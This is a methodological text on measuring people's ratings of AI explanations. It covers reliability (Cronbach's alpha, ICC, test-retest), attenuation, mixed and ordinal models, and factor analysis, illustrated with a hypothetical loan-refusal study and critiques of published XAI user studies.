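Alpha does not measure how stable scores are over time. Cronbach gave the example of students who fill in a checklist about each day's class. The items might agree closely with one another even if the scores changed from day to day with the topic. To check whether people's ratings of a refusal letter are stable, the loan team would have to ask the same people to rate the same letter again, for example a week later.

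### Checking individual items

Item-total correlation is the correlation between one item and the total score. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, expect at least .50 for each item of their questionnaire about people's experience of AI explanations. Their formula includes the item in the total, so each item correlates partly with itself. This has little effect with 18 items, but in a scale of four unrelated items with equal variances, every item would correlate .50 with the total. The corrected version leaves the item out of the total, which makes it safer for short scales.

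In the loan data, each item has a corrected correlation of .55 with the total of the other seven. All eight items would pass, even though the total mixes two constructs. Each item correlates .70 with the other three in its own group, so the team should run this check separately for clarity and usefulness.

Software also reports what alpha would be without each item. Suppose three clarity items correlate .6 with one another, but "I could find the main reason quickly" correlates only .1 with each of them. Alpha for the four is .68, and without that item it is .82. Before deleting the item, the team should find out why its correlations are low. People may have misread it, or someone may have forgotten to rescore a reversed item, though that usually makes the correlations negative. The item may also be fine but the only one about finding information, in which case deleting it would raise alpha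 by removing a part of clarity the team meant to measure.

### Paraphrases and pooled explanations

Items that repeat one another raise alpha for a similar reason. Suppose that half of the variance of any clarity item reflects overall clarity, 30% reflects one aspect of it, such as wording or layout, and 20% is random error. The team could write four items about four different aspects or four paraphrases about wording:

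| Scale | Correlation between items | Alpha | Share of the score due to overall clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four aspects | .50 | .80 | 80% |
| Four paraphrases | .80 | .94 | 59% |

The paraphrases have a higher alpha but measure clarity less well. The effect may be even stronger with real paraphrases, since people who notice the repetition can copy their last answer. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* proposes a correction for overlapping wording, while the review of dementia scales suggests treating any alpha above .90 with suspicion. Wijekoon and colleagues treat correlations of .80 or more between items as a sign of redundancy. The six perceived-predictability items have an average correlation of .804, so their alpha of .961 partly reflects how similar the statements are.

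Pooling people who rated explanations of different quality can raise alpha even if nobody answers more consistently. Researchers who validate a scale often show some people a good explanation and others a deliberately bad one, then calculate alpha for everyone together. In the clarity example, the four-item average has an opinion variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2, so its reliability is .80. If the team pooled two groups of equal size whose averages differed by two points, the difference would add 1.0 to the variance without adding any error. Reliability would rise to 1.8 / 2.0 = .90.

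The higher figure is correct for a mixture of good and bad explanations, but it is too high for people who have all seen the same one. Sijtsma and Pfadt stress that reliability belongs to a particular combination of test, group and procedure. Pooling raises reliability more when the explanations differ more. In the loan study, a gap of 0.4 points on clarity would add only 0.04 to the variance and raise reliability from .80 to .81. For the scale by Schuff and colleagues, removing the differences between the five system versions lowers the estimate only from .961 to about .95, so pooling explains little of the lower alpha in their second experiment. It is safest to report alpha for each group as well as for the whole sample.

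### Confidence intervals and two-item scales

An alpha calculated from a sample is an estimate, but authors often report it without a confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the population. Leonard Feldt's method for calculating the interval assumes that the items are equivalent and the scores are normally distributed. By this method, an alpha of .80 for four items has a 95% interval of about .75 to .84 with 200 people, and .65 to .90 with 30. A small pilot therefore can't settle whether a scale's alpha is above .70. *Results on the Standard Error of the Coefficient Alpha Index of Reliability* finds that longer scales and stronger correlations between items also make the estimate more precise.

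For a two-item scale, researchers often use the Spearman–Brown coefficient, 2r / (1 + r), which equals standardised alpha with k = 2. If the items correlate .60, the coefficient is 1.2 / 1.6 = .75. It is slightly too high when the items have unequal variances. Cronbach calculated that it is about 5% above the more exact value when one half of a test has a standard deviation 1.5 times that of the other and the two halves correlate .60. The bigger drawback of a two-item scale is that when the items disagree, researchers cannot tell from the data which one is at fault.

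The general Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when a scale becomes n times as long:

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

Raising the reliability of a four-item clarity scale from .80 to .90 would take 2.25 times as many items, or nine in total. This assumes that the five new items are as good as the old ones and do not paraphrase them.

### The .70 rule

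Researchers usually credit the .70 threshold to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally accepted .70 for the early stages of research but recommended at least .90 when important decisions about individuals depend on the score. Later authors often cited .70 without this context. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, traced several such rules to their supposed origins and found that those sources only partly supported them.

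A fixed threshold also favours long scales, since 18 items can reach an alpha of .70 with an average correlation of only .11 between them. It also gives a team that falls just short a reason to drop items until the scale passes. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* examined three very large collections of published alphas, including more than 30,000 from journals of the American Psychological Association. It found more values at exactly .70 than justifiable measurement practices could explain. The excess could come from researchers adjusting scales to fit their own data, which the paper calls alpha-hacking, or from journals favouring studies that pass.

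The reliability a study needs depends on how the researchers will use the scores. For judgements about individuals, *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) recommends looking at the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one person's score. It equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of (1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 1.0 and a reliability of .80, it is 0.45 points, so a participant who scores 4.0 on clarity could easily have a settled opinion between 3.1 and 4.9.

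The average score of 100 such people is much more precise. Its standard error is 0.10, and removing all measurement error would only reduce this to 0.09. Raising reliability from .80 to .90 would therefore help very little when comparing explanation A with explanation B.

### What unreliability costs

Correlations suffer more. Suppose the loan team also gives participants a test of how well they understood the refusal, and the true correlation between perceived clarity and understanding is .50. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation that the team observes, an effect called attenuation:

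observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

With reliabilities of .80 for the clarity score and .70 for the test, the team would expect to observe a correlation of .50 × √(.80 × .70) = .37. The two measures would appear to share 14% of their variance, although the underlying attributes share 25%. The team would need about 54 people instead of 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% level. *On the (Non-)Precision of Psychological Measures in Security and Privacy Research* argues that imprecise measures undermine estimates of effect size and threaten replication in that field, where researchers often treat alpha as the whole of reliability. XAI studies that relate ratings to behaviour have the same problem.

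Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation by dividing .37 by √(.80 × .70). But Sijtsma and Pfadt warn that using lower bounds on reliability, such as alpha, can make the corrected correlation too high. If the questions in the understanding test covered very different facts, its alpha might be .50 even though its reliability was .70. Using alpha, the team would get a corrected correlation of .59 instead of .50.

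The correction also limits how much of a weak correlation a researcher can attribute to unreliable measures. If the observed correlation between clarity and understanding were .10, correcting for reliabilities of .80 and .70 would raise it only to .13. Random error would then be a poor explanation for why people who found the letter clear had not understood it better.

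## Handling repeated ratings and disagreement between raters

A participant may give explanation A a clarity score of 4.5 because they rate generously, because the explanation is unusually good, because it suits their preference for text over charts, or because they are in a good mood that day. Every rating mixes the effects of the person, the explanation, the combination of the two and the occasion. Cronbach's alpha cannot separate these effects because it compares one person's answers to different items about one explanation at one sitting. All four effects push those answers in the same direction, so each can raise alpha.

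Separating a rater's general generosity from their reaction to a particular explanation takes repeated ratings. The same person has to rate an explanation twice, or rate several explanations, and several people have to rate each one. In the loan study, 100 people rated each letter, but each person read only one letter, once, so the team can't tell whether someone who gave a high rating is generous in general or just liked that letter.

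### Asking the same people again

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It comes closest to Schrum and colleagues' definition of a reliable scale as one that gives repeatable results for the same participant.

Suppose the clarity scores for explanation A have a variance of 1.0. Lasting opinions account for 0.6 of it, people's mood or attention that day for 0.2, and random error in the separate answers for 0.2. Alpha would be (0.6 + 0.2) / 1.0 = .80, since mood and attention affect all four items alike. If the same people rated the explanation again a week later, their mood and attention would be different, and the two sets of scores would correlate 0.6 / 1.0 = .60.

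The gap between the two sittings should be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that their opinions don't change. Most letters are also easier to follow on a second reading, which could raise scores. If everyone's score rose by half a point, the correlation between the two sittings would still be perfect, so the team should compare the average scores too.

### Agreement between raters

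Now suppose the team explains 40 different refusals and has several people rate each explanation. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the explanations themselves:

ICC for one rater = V_E / (V_E + V_P + V_R)

ICC for the mean of k raters = V_E / (V_E + (V_P + V_R) / k)

V_E is the variance between explanations, and V_P is the variance between people in how generously they rate. V_R is the remaining variance, including how well an explanation suits a particular person and the effects of the occasion. Papers often write these two coefficients as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k).

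If the three variances are .10, .30 and .60, the ICC for one rater is .10. One person's rating is then a poor guide to how an explanation compares with the others. With 24 raters per explanation, the ICC for the mean is .10 / (.10 + .90 / 24) = .73. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result if raters are treated as items. With three raters, the ICC would be only .25, and reaching .80 would take 36 raters.

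These formulas treat generosity as error, which is right when different people rate different explanations. If the same 24 people rated all 40, each person's generosity would affect every explanation equally and cancel out of the comparison. The ICC for the mean would then be .10 / (.10 + .60 / 24) = .80. The two versions of the ICC can differ a good deal, so a paper should specify which one it used.

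Other agreement coefficients are common. *iFlip* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters and differs from Cronbach's alpha. In that study, three people rated explanations for ten news items. If the ICC for one rater were .10, averages from three people would be mostly noise.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) reports agreement between raters as weighted kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was .42 for correctness, .30 for utility and .33 for consistency. The paper argues that noisy, subjective ratings are exactly what human assessment of explanations consists of, although researchers usually take values this low as a sign of poor annotation.

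People can reasonably differ about perceived quality. If half of the applicants liked paragraphs and disliked charts, and the other half felt the opposite, both formats would get middling averages and the ICC would be close to zero. The bank could still act on that result by letting people choose their format. But the ICC would also be close to zero if everyone had answered at random. To distinguish real preferences from random answers, the team would need some people to rate the same explanations again.

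### A study of counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "With €3,000 less debt, you would have received the loan." Researchers have devised many metrics for such explanations that a computer can calculate without human ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether seven of these metrics correspond to people's ratings.

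They trained a model on each of three datasets, on whether mushrooms are edible, people's obesity levels and heart disease. They chose 85 of the counterfactuals they generated, covering a wide range of metric values: 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. After excluding one person who failed the attention checks, they had 167 participants, who each rated 12 explanations. This produced 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per explanation.

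Each set had five questions, on whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The answers ran from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), with an "I don't know" option. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers, which had a Cronbach's alpha of .88, into a combined quality score.

Agreement between individuals was nevertheless low. Someone who likes an explanation will tend to answer all five questions favourably even if the next person dislikes it, so each person's answers can be consistent while raters disagree. The paper gives no values for either ICC, but describes the one for single raters as low and the one for averages as higher but still modest.

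Its other figures allow a rough estimate of the ICC. The combined score averaged 2.10, with a spread of 0.22 that is presumably the standard deviation of the 85 explanation averages. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, the ICC would be about .10 for one rater and .72 for the mean of 24. If it was 0.8, the ICCs would be about .04 and .47.

The metrics mostly predicted the ratings poorly. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score (*r* = .31). The trust score measures how much closer the altered case lies to the class the model assigns it than to any other class. The other six correlations were all weaker than .10. The results also differed by dataset. For mushrooms, several metrics, including the number of changed features, had correlations of −.38 to −.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, the significant correlations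 were mostly positive, and for heart disease, no correlations were significant.

How much this rules out depends on the number of explanations and the reliability of their average ratings. Suppose a metric's true correlation with perceived quality is .50 and the averages have a reliability of .73. Attenuation reduces the expected correlation to .50 × √.73 = .43, and a study of 30 explanations has about a two in three chance of detecting a significant correlation. With a reliability of .47, the chance is below one half. Liedeker and colleagues calculated that they had 80% power to detect correlations of .50 or more in each dataset, but the .50 refers to the observed correlation, after attenuation.

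Unreliable ratings can't explain the correlations near zero, since correcting an observed correlation of .10 for a reliability as low as .47 raises it only to .15. Chance is a bigger problem, because with 30 explanations an observed correlation of .10 has a 95% confidence interval from −.27 to .44. With all 85, the interval runs from −.12 to .31. The pooled results are therefore fairly good evidence that most of these metrics have no strong relationship with ratings that holds across subjects, but a moderate relationship within any one dataset is still possible. More participants would make the average ratings more reliable, but narrowing these intervals much would require more explanations.

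The differences between datasets are harder to interpret. Seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets make 126 correlations, of which about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The direction of the correlations is also uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues conclude from the negative correlations that people judging mushrooms preferred fewer and smaller changes. But in their response format a low number is a favourable answer, and they don't mention reversing the scores. If they didn't reverse them, those correlations would mean people preferred more changes.

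They also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. Even the best, random forests, did worse on average than always predicting the mean rating. One combination explained 33% of the variance in satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, but it was the best of 127 combinations tested on 25 explanations.

### Counting ratings as people

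Liedeker and colleagues averaged the ratings of each explanation before correlating them with the metrics, so their 2,004 sets of ratings became 85 data points. Treating every rating as if it came from a different person will overstate the precision of a study's results.

Suppose 166 people each rate six explanations, as in a study of fake-review detection, which makes 996 ratings. If two ratings by the same person typically correlate .5, the second tells the researchers less than a rating by someone new would. The effective number of ratings is:

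effective number = total ratings / (1 + (ratings per person − 1) × within-person correlation)

This gives an effective number of 996 / (1 + 5 × .5) = 996 / 3.5 = 285 ratings. The formula applies to an overall average, or to a comparison between groups of different people. The true standard error is √3.5 = 1.87 times the one that software would report if it treated the 996 ratings as independent. Researchers who used the software's standard error to compare two groups that did not really differ would find a significant difference about 29% of the time instead of 5%. More ratings from the same people would not help much, because the effective number can never exceed 166 / .5 = 332.

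The same correlation is an advantage when each person rates both explanations, A and B. If 100 people rated both, a generous person would raise both scores and leave the difference unchanged. With a within-person correlation of .5, the comparison would be as precise as one with 400 people who each rated one explanation. But anyone reading the second explanation already knows why the bank refused the loan, so the team should show A first to half of the people and B first to the rest.

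### Mixed models

A mixed model handles these dependencies without averaging the ratings first. It combines fixed effects, which are the differences the researchers want to estimate, with random effects, which describe how much people or explanations vary around them. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, give a standard formula for comparing systems that generate text. For a larger loan study with many refusals, each explained in both formats, it would be:

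rating ~ format + (format | participant) + (format | refusal)

The first term is the average difference between paragraphs and charts. The second allows participants to differ in how generous they are (a random intercept) and in how much they prefer one format (a random slope). The third allows refusals to differ in their average rating and in the effect of format, since some decisions are harder to explain than others and a chart may work better for some.

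Random effects for refusals matter if the team wants to draw conclusions about the formats in general. Suppose the advantage of paragraphs varies between refusals with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A study of one refusal that found an advantage of 0.4 would be compatible with an average advantage from about −0.2 to 1.0, no matter how many people took part. With 20 refusals, this source of uncertainty shrinks to about 0.13 points either way. The original loan study used one refusal, so no statistical model can estimate this variation from its data.

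### Treating Likert scores as interval data

The calculations so far have treated the answers as interval data, which have equal steps, rather than ordinal data, which give only an order. Methodologists have argued for decades about whether researchers may average Likert answers and analyse them with parametric methods such as the t-test, which compares two means. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* separates concerns about measurement from the assumptions of statistical tests. A t-test might have the right error rate even if nobody could say what a difference of 0.4 points means.

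People who favor ordinal analysis usually recommend a cumulative link model. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain that this model assumes a continuous opinion behind each answer, with cutpoints where the answer changes from one option to the next. If opinions follow a standard normal distribution and 10% of people choose 1, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the distribution lies below it. If another 15% choose 2, the next cutpoint is at −0.67. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced. The model estimates how far a better explanation shifts the whole distribution. An upward shift of 0.5 would reduce the share choosing 1 from 10% to about 4%.

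*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* examined articles in three psychology journals and found that every one that analysed ordinal data had treated them as interval data. It shows that this can produce false positives, miss real effects and even reverse the order of two groups. An invented case shows how a reversal can happen. Opinions of explanation A are slightly better on average than opinions of explanation B (0.2 against 0), but they are twice as spread out (a standard deviation of 1.5 against 0.75). With cutpoints at −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, people would answer as follows:

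| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 13% | 8% | 11% | 13% | 55% | 3.9 |
| Explanation B | 2% | 7% | 16% | 25% | 50% | 4.1 |

Explanation B has the higher mean rating because the scale stops at 5, so people who like explanation A very much cannot rate it any higher. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, note that the interval approach cannot account for unequal spread of this kind. The basic cumulative link model also assumes equal spread, so it would probably get this case wrong too. Researchers have to choose the version that lets the spread differ.

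Norman (2010), however, defends parametric tests in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* summarises the case for them, citing real and simulated data that show they work with Likert data and are generally more robust than the non-parametric alternatives, many of which use only the rank order of the answers. A simulation in *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* also supports parametric tests, with only a modest loss of power compared with continuous data, which a sample about 25% larger would make up for.

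In *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020), a paper on factor analysis, Robitzsch objects instead that ordinal models usually assume the unobserved opinions are normally distributed, which may be just as false as assuming equal steps.

Howcroft and Rieser simulated evaluations of generated text and found that ordinal mixed models always had more power than linear ones. With 50 texts, the ordinal model was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. But they generated the data from an ordinal model, which favors the ordinal analysis. They first fit that model to real ratings, so the simulated data are probably close to what such studies collect.

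Much of the disagreement concerns single items, on which Schrum and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive. They accept parametric tests for scores that combine several items, provided researchers check the tests' other assumptions. Syiem and Velloso note that some critics reject averaging even for these scores.

In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) think both sides overlook a more basic problem. They recommend first checking whether one group's answers are higher across the whole response scale. In the table above, neither explanation's ratings are, because explanation A received more 5s and also more 1s. Neither a t-test nor a rank test would reveal this. In their example, college students report feeling sad more often on average than Marines do, yet 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students say they are always sad.

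For the loan study, with 100 people per group and scores averaged over four items, a linear analysis seems reasonable unless the scores cluster at one end of the scale. The team should publish the full distribution of answers to each item and check whether an ordinal model changes the conclusion. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) fitted both linear and ordinal models to viewers' ratings of video captions, with random intercepts for participants and videos. The check was more important for ratings of understanding, where up to 37% of answers in a condition were the highest possible rating, than for ratings of quality, which were less skewed.

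### What audits have found

The 110 papers that Schrum and colleagues reviewed came from four years of a leading robotics conference. The most common problems were:

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not report checking the assumptions of a parametric test | 56% |
| Had a flaw in the scale's design or reporting, such as too few items or no Cronbach's alpha | 37% |
| Reported means and standard deviations for single items | 31% |
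| Applied parametric tests to single items without checking for skewed answers | 21% |
| Tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for the number of tests | 11% |

Only three papers passed on both design and testing, but the standard was strict. A paper could fail for not reporting a check its researchers had made, or for taking the other side in the dispute over single items. Schrum and colleagues say their review does not refute any paper's conclusions, and they admit to making such mistakes themselves. The uncorrected tests look more serious. When Schrum and colleagues applied a correction to the papers that had omitted it, an average of 40% of the results in each paper were no longer significant, although their correction was conservative.

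More recently, Syiem and Velloso audited 94 papers from the 2024 CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Of 527 identifiable tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed interval data. These included 154 tests that researchers often choose because they are non-parametric, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. Only ten analyses used cumulative link models. Syiem and Velloso count established multi-item questionnaires as ordinal, so Schrum and colleagues would presumably accept some of the 319.

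To show that the choice can matter, Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of four ways to learn a puzzle in virtual reality. In the original analysis, none of the nine workload ratings differed significantly between conditions. Using cumulative link models, they found that people who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = .019) and more stress (p = .037) than people who practised actively. This is weak evidence for ordinal models, because comparing three conditions with active practice on nine ratings makes 27 tests, and one or two would be expected to be significant by chance. The original analysis also tested all four conditions at once, so the two analyses tested slightly different hypotheses.

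## Testing whether the items measure one thing or several

The loan team's eight items had an alpha of .83 even though they fall into two groups. Factor analysis can reveal such groups because it uses the pattern of correlations among the items, which alpha reduces to an average.

### From correlations to factors

A loading describes how strongly an item reflects a factor. When an item reflects only one factor, its standardised loading is its correlation with that factor. Loadings predict how any two items should correlate:

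items on the same factor: loading × loading

items on different factors: loading × loading × correlation between the factors

In the loan data, two items of the same kind correlate .6. If all the loadings are equal, each must be √.6 = .77. A clarity item and a usefulness item correlate only .2, so the two factors must correlate .2 / .6 = .33. The team's two average scores correlate slightly less (.29) because they contain random error.

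Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find a structure in the data, and they let every item load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, they state beforehand how many factors there are and which items belong to each. They usually fix all the other loadings at zero, then check how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023) reviewed 1,011 confirmatory models from 221 studies in a journal of psychological assessment, and 91% let each item load on only one factor. The loan team wrote its items for two constructs, so it already has a structure to test.

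### Counting factors

Most methods for choosing the number of factors use eigenvalues. Software first finds the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their variance as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. These sums are called principal components. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, where each item counts as 1, so the eigenvalues for a scale with eight items add up to 8.

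The loan data have eigenvalues of 3.6, 2.0 and six of .4. The first component adds up all eight items, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × .6 + 4 × .2 = 3.6. The second subtracts the usefulness items from the clarity items, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × .6 − 4 × .2 = 2.0. The other six reflect differences between items of the same kind, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − .6 = .4.

One common rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Another method uses a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher looks for the point where the curve flattens. Both methods suggest two factors here, but real data rarely give such a clear result. Some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance even when the items have nothing in common, so the first rule regularly keeps too many factors, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains.

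Parallel analysis allows for this. The researcher generates, say, 100 sets of random numbers with as many people and items as the real data, and calculates their eigenvalues. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding random one. With 200 people and eight items, the first three random eigenvalues are typically about 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1. In the loan data, the first two eigenvalues (3.6 and 2.0) are far above their random counterparts, and the third (.4) is well below.

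A factor can pass parallel analysis without being important. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale*, parallel analysis supported four factors, with eigenvalues of 14.97, 1.51, 0.57 and 0.36. The fourth was above the threshold from random data, 0.23, but much smaller than the first.

A principal components analysis with a scree plot is not a confirmatory test, because no result would count against the proposed scale. Even random answers have principal components. Components also summarise all the variance in the items, including error, whereas factor analysis separates what the items share from what is specific to each. In the loan data, all eight items load .67 on the first component, which captures 45% of the variance (3.6 / 8). A team could present this as support for a single "explanation quality" score, even though the items measure two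 things. *Risky Business* also distinguishes methods based on eigenvalues from those that assess how well a model fits the data.

### Checking how well a model fits

Suppose the loan team runs a confirmatory analysis with one factor. The best-fitting model, estimated by the usual method of maximum likelihood, has loadings of about .76 for one group of items and .38 for the other. If the usefulness items have the lower loadings, the model predicts that they correlate .38 × .38 = .14 with one another, but they actually correlate .6.

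Fit indices summarise such discrepancies. The chi-squared statistic tests whether the model reproduces the data exactly apart from chance. Real models hardly ever do, so large samples reject almost all of them. RMSEA relates the misfit to the sample size and the model's degrees of freedom (df), which are the number of ways the data could have contradicted it:

RMSEA = √((chi-squared − df) / ((N − 1) × df))

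For the one-factor model, RMSEA is √((291 − 20) / (199 × 20)) = .26. SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are all unrelated.

| | One factor | Two factors | Conventional standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (df) | 291 (20) | 0 (19) | p above .05 |
| RMSEA | .26 | .00 | .06 or lower |
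| SRMR | .20 | .00 | .08 or lower |
| CFI | .60 | 1.00 | .95 or higher |

The two-factor model fits perfectly only because the invented correlations contain no sampling error.

The conventional cutoffs for the last three indices come from a 1999 simulation study by Hu and Bentler, which used three factors with five items each. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, show that the indices also depend on features such as the number of items, the response options and the size of the loadings. Weak items can make a wrong model harder to detect. If all the correlations in the loan data were half as large (.3 and .1), the two factors would still correlate .33, but the one-factor model's RMSEA would fall to about .10 and its SRMR to .09, just outside the usual limit. Groskurth and colleagues recommend cutoffs tailored to the study,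 and *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* reviews four ways to generate them by simulation. A simpler safeguard is to compare rival models on the same data, as in the table above.

Confirmatory analysis needs fairly large samples. One rule of thumb is 20 people for each quantity the model estimates. The two-factor loan model estimates 17 (eight loadings, eight error variances and one correlation), so it would need 340 people by this rule. A sample of 200 is easier to defend when loadings are as high as .77, but splitting it into one half for exploring and another for confirming would leave too few people in each. For 24% of the models that Goretzko and colleagues reviewed, the articles did not say whether the researchers had used a new sample for the confirmatory step.

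### Telling two factors apart

A two-factor model can fit the data better than a one-factor model even when the factors are too similar to treat as separate constructs. Discriminant validity requires evidence that a score differs from measures of other constructs, and XAI researchers commonly check it in two ways.

The first uses the average variance extracted (AVE), which is the mean of the squared loadings of a construct's items. The AVE for the clarity construct is .77² = .60, so the factor accounts for 60% of the variance in a typical clarity item. An AVE of .50 or more is a common standard for convergent validity. The Fornell–Larcker criterion requires the square root of each construct's AVE to exceed its correlation with every other construct. In the loan study, the square root is √.60 = .77, well above the correlation of .33.

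The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between items directly:

HTMT = mean correlation between items of different constructs / √(mean correlation within one construct × mean correlation within the other)

The HTMT ratio for clarity and usefulness is .2 / √(.6 × .6) = .33. Researchers usually worry when it exceeds .85 or .90. HTMT and the Fornell–Larcker criterion can disagree. If clarity items correlated .5 with usefulness items, the factors would correlate .83, which fails the Fornell–Larcker criterion because it is above .77 but passes the HTMT limit of .85.

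### Six names for one preference

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* shows that reliable scores can fail these checks badly. It compared two ways of explaining why an AI system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One coloured individual words in the review. The other was a short list of reasons written by a language model. For example, one reason listed for a review of gym gloves was that the reviewer claimed both to have used the gloves for months and not to have used them yet.

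The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. The remaining 166 each judged six reviews, with both explanations on screen. They answered 13 items on a five-point scale from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting". The items were meant to measure six constructs:

| Construct | Items | Alpha | √AVE | Highest correlation with another construct |
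|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3 | .88 | .84 | .99 (satisfaction) |
| Satisfaction | 2 | .86 | .87 | .99 (understandability) |
| Trust | 2 | .83 | .84 | .97 (understandability) |
| Decision support | 2 | .85 | .86 | .96 (trust) |
| Persuasiveness | 2 | .71 | .76 | .95 (decision support) |
| Cognitive load | 2 | .87 | .89 | .35 (satisfaction) |

All six scales meet the usual standards for alpha and AVE. But the first five correlate with one another at .87 to .99, and all ten pairs fail the Fornell–Larcker criterion. Their HTMT values are all above .85, and seven are above .90. Only cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation requires, is distinct from the other scales.

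These are correlations between factors, which exclude random error. The ordinary satisfaction and understandability scores, which include it, would correlate at only about .99 × √(.86 × .88) = .86. Nearly all of the 26% of variance they don't share would be error, so the lower correlation is not good evidence that satisfaction and understandability are distinct qualities.

The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the answers to specific questions. Someone who liked the list of reasons might rate it as more satisfying, trustworthy and helpful without considering each quality separately. There may also have been only one quality to perceive. If the list really was better in all these respects, and people differed only in how much better they found it, honest and careful answers would produce the same correlations.

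Some items are also very similar. When the system has called a review fake, believing that "the AI made the right decision" is almost the same as being convinced that the review is fake, yet the first item belongs to trust and the second to persuasiveness. But overlapping wording can't fully explain the correlations, because the highest was between satisfaction and understandability, whose items cover different things.

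The comparative format probably contributed as well. Every item asked people to compare the same two explanations, and every option except the neutral midpoint described one of them as "better", so anyone with a clear favourite could choose the same side each time. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* notes that careless people who give identical answers throughout a survey raise the correlations between different constructs. The attention checks should have removed some careless people, but the format makes it easy for attentive people to answer the same way.

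The format also makes it hard to know why cognitive load stood apart. Its items were the only ones that described something bad, such as "It was more mentally demanding to understand the explanation." A person who found the coloured words harder to understand could answer "Much better Word-highlighting", because the statement described the coloured words better, or "Much better Language-based", because the list was easier. The researchers reversed the scores for these items, so they would have recorded the second answer as meaning that the list was more demanding.

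The cognitive load score averaged 0.83 in favour of the list, on a scale from −2 to +2, with a standard deviation of 1.25. The other five averages were between 1.04 and 1.33, with standard deviations of just over 1. By a rough calculation, if the true average for cognitive load was 1.1 and 12% of answers were reversed by mistake, the average would fall to about 0.84 and the standard deviation would rise to about 1.25, almost exactly as observed. The same mistakes would lower a true correlation of .90 with satisfaction only to about .56, still well above .35. Misread items may therefore explain part of the gap, and effort may really be a separate matter.

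The published data don't distinguish between these possibilities. An experiment could do so by showing people explanations that are good in one respect and bad in another. In the loan study, "We refused your application because your score was 540 and we require 600" would be easy to follow but of little help to an applicant deciding what to do next. If people rated it high on both clarity and usefulness, that would point to a halo effect. If they rated it high on clarity and low on usefulness, that would show they can tell the two apart. A high correlation in another study might then only mean that its explanations were good or bad in every respect. A separate group of people should rate each explanation, to remove the effect of the comparative format.

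### Was it right to keep six scores?

The researchers kept all six constructs because each was reliable and had good convergent validity, and because earlier research treats them as distinct and useful. Reliability and convergent validity don't show whether the constructs' scores differ from one another. The earlier research shows that the concepts differ, but not that these 13 items measured the differences. The researchers acknowledge the problem and describe differences between the constructs as provisional.

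Their main result, that participants clearly preferred the list of reasons, does not depend on how many constructs the items measure. The significance tests treated all 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person gave ratings for six reviews. The result would hold even if each person had given the same answers for all six, because the smallest *t* statistic would fall only from 21 to about 8.6.

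The claim that each dimension "independently" favoured the list is weaker, because five of the six significant results are close to being the same result. The ranking of the constructs, with satisfaction highest and cognitive load lowest, is also hard to interpret. Two scores can correlate at .99 and still have different averages, but the difference may come from how strongly the items are worded.

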